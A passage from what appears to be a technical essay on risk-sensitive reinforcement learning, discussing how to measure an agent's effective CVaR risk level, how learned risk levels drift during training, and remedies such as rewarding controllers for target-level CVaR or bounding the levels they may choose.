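The agent has to learn the gambles before its choices can show its risk preference, and a preference in a toy gamble may not carry over to a driving task. The alternative is to freeze the policy, run it on fresh episodes without exploratory actions, and compare its CVaR at several levels with that of policies trained at other levels. If a policy trained at 0.1 has the best CVaR at 0.5 but another policy beats it at 0.1, its effective level is too high. The episodes must be fresh because, when a policy is picked for its good tail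 on one set of episodes, part of that result is probably luck. There must also be enough of them, since the worst 5% of 1,000 episodes is only 50 episodes.

A poor CVaR at the target level may mean that the agent is acting on the wrong risk level or that it learned badly, and tail returns can't distinguish between the two. Tail returns also narrow the agent's level only to a range. In the original A/B choice, A is the best policy at every level below 0.5, so A's returns are consistent with any of those levels.

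To detect drift, a designer would repeat these tests during training and compare the results with the nominal level. Moskovitz et al. and Qiu et al. plotted the nominal levels their controllers chose. Lim and Malik calculated switching points and measured the tails of trained policies, but they didn't track an effective level during training.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Experiments by Lim and Malik and by Moghimi and Ku give the most direct support for tracking the threshold through the episode. This addresses the mistake of reapplying a fixed level in each state, but not the problem of a controller that picks its own level.

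Ending training with a phase at the target level, as the maze and option exercise schedules do, would stop a learned level from influencing the objective. But such a phase can't be relied on to undo the effects of earlier training, since the schedule-only maze agent had one too. In the 0-or-20 game, it would fail for any policy gradient agent that began the phase choosing A more than half the time, because more training at the target level would only make that agent more likely to choose A.

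If a controller must choose the level, the designer can reward it for CVaR at the target instead of for average return. The function h given above for CVaR, with a suitable threshold in place of q, scores each episode separately, so the controller doesn't have to wait for a large batch of episodes. With a target of 0.25 and a threshold of 6, action A scores 6 every time. B scores 6 when it succeeds and −18 when it fails, an average of 1.2. A bandit trained on these scores would on average favour levels that lead to A, as the designer wanted. However, the threshold would have to change as the agent improved, and rare scores as low as −18 would make the bandit's choices noisy. TOP's bandit used the change in total reward and RMIX used prediction error, so neither experiment tests this signal.

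The designer can also bound the level a controller may choose. With a target of 0.25 and a permitted range of 0.2 to 0.3, a return-seeking selector could never reach 0.5 and would keep choosing A. Bounds limit the damage without changing the incentive, so the selector will tend towards the upper bound wherever a higher level earns more. Moskovitz and colleagues tried eleven sets of permitted values for β on two tasks, but they compared the rewards, not how close each agent stayed to a chosen attitude to risk. A bound on the nominal level also works only if the agent acts on that level, which isn't assured when the same network can shift its values to compensate, as in RMIX.
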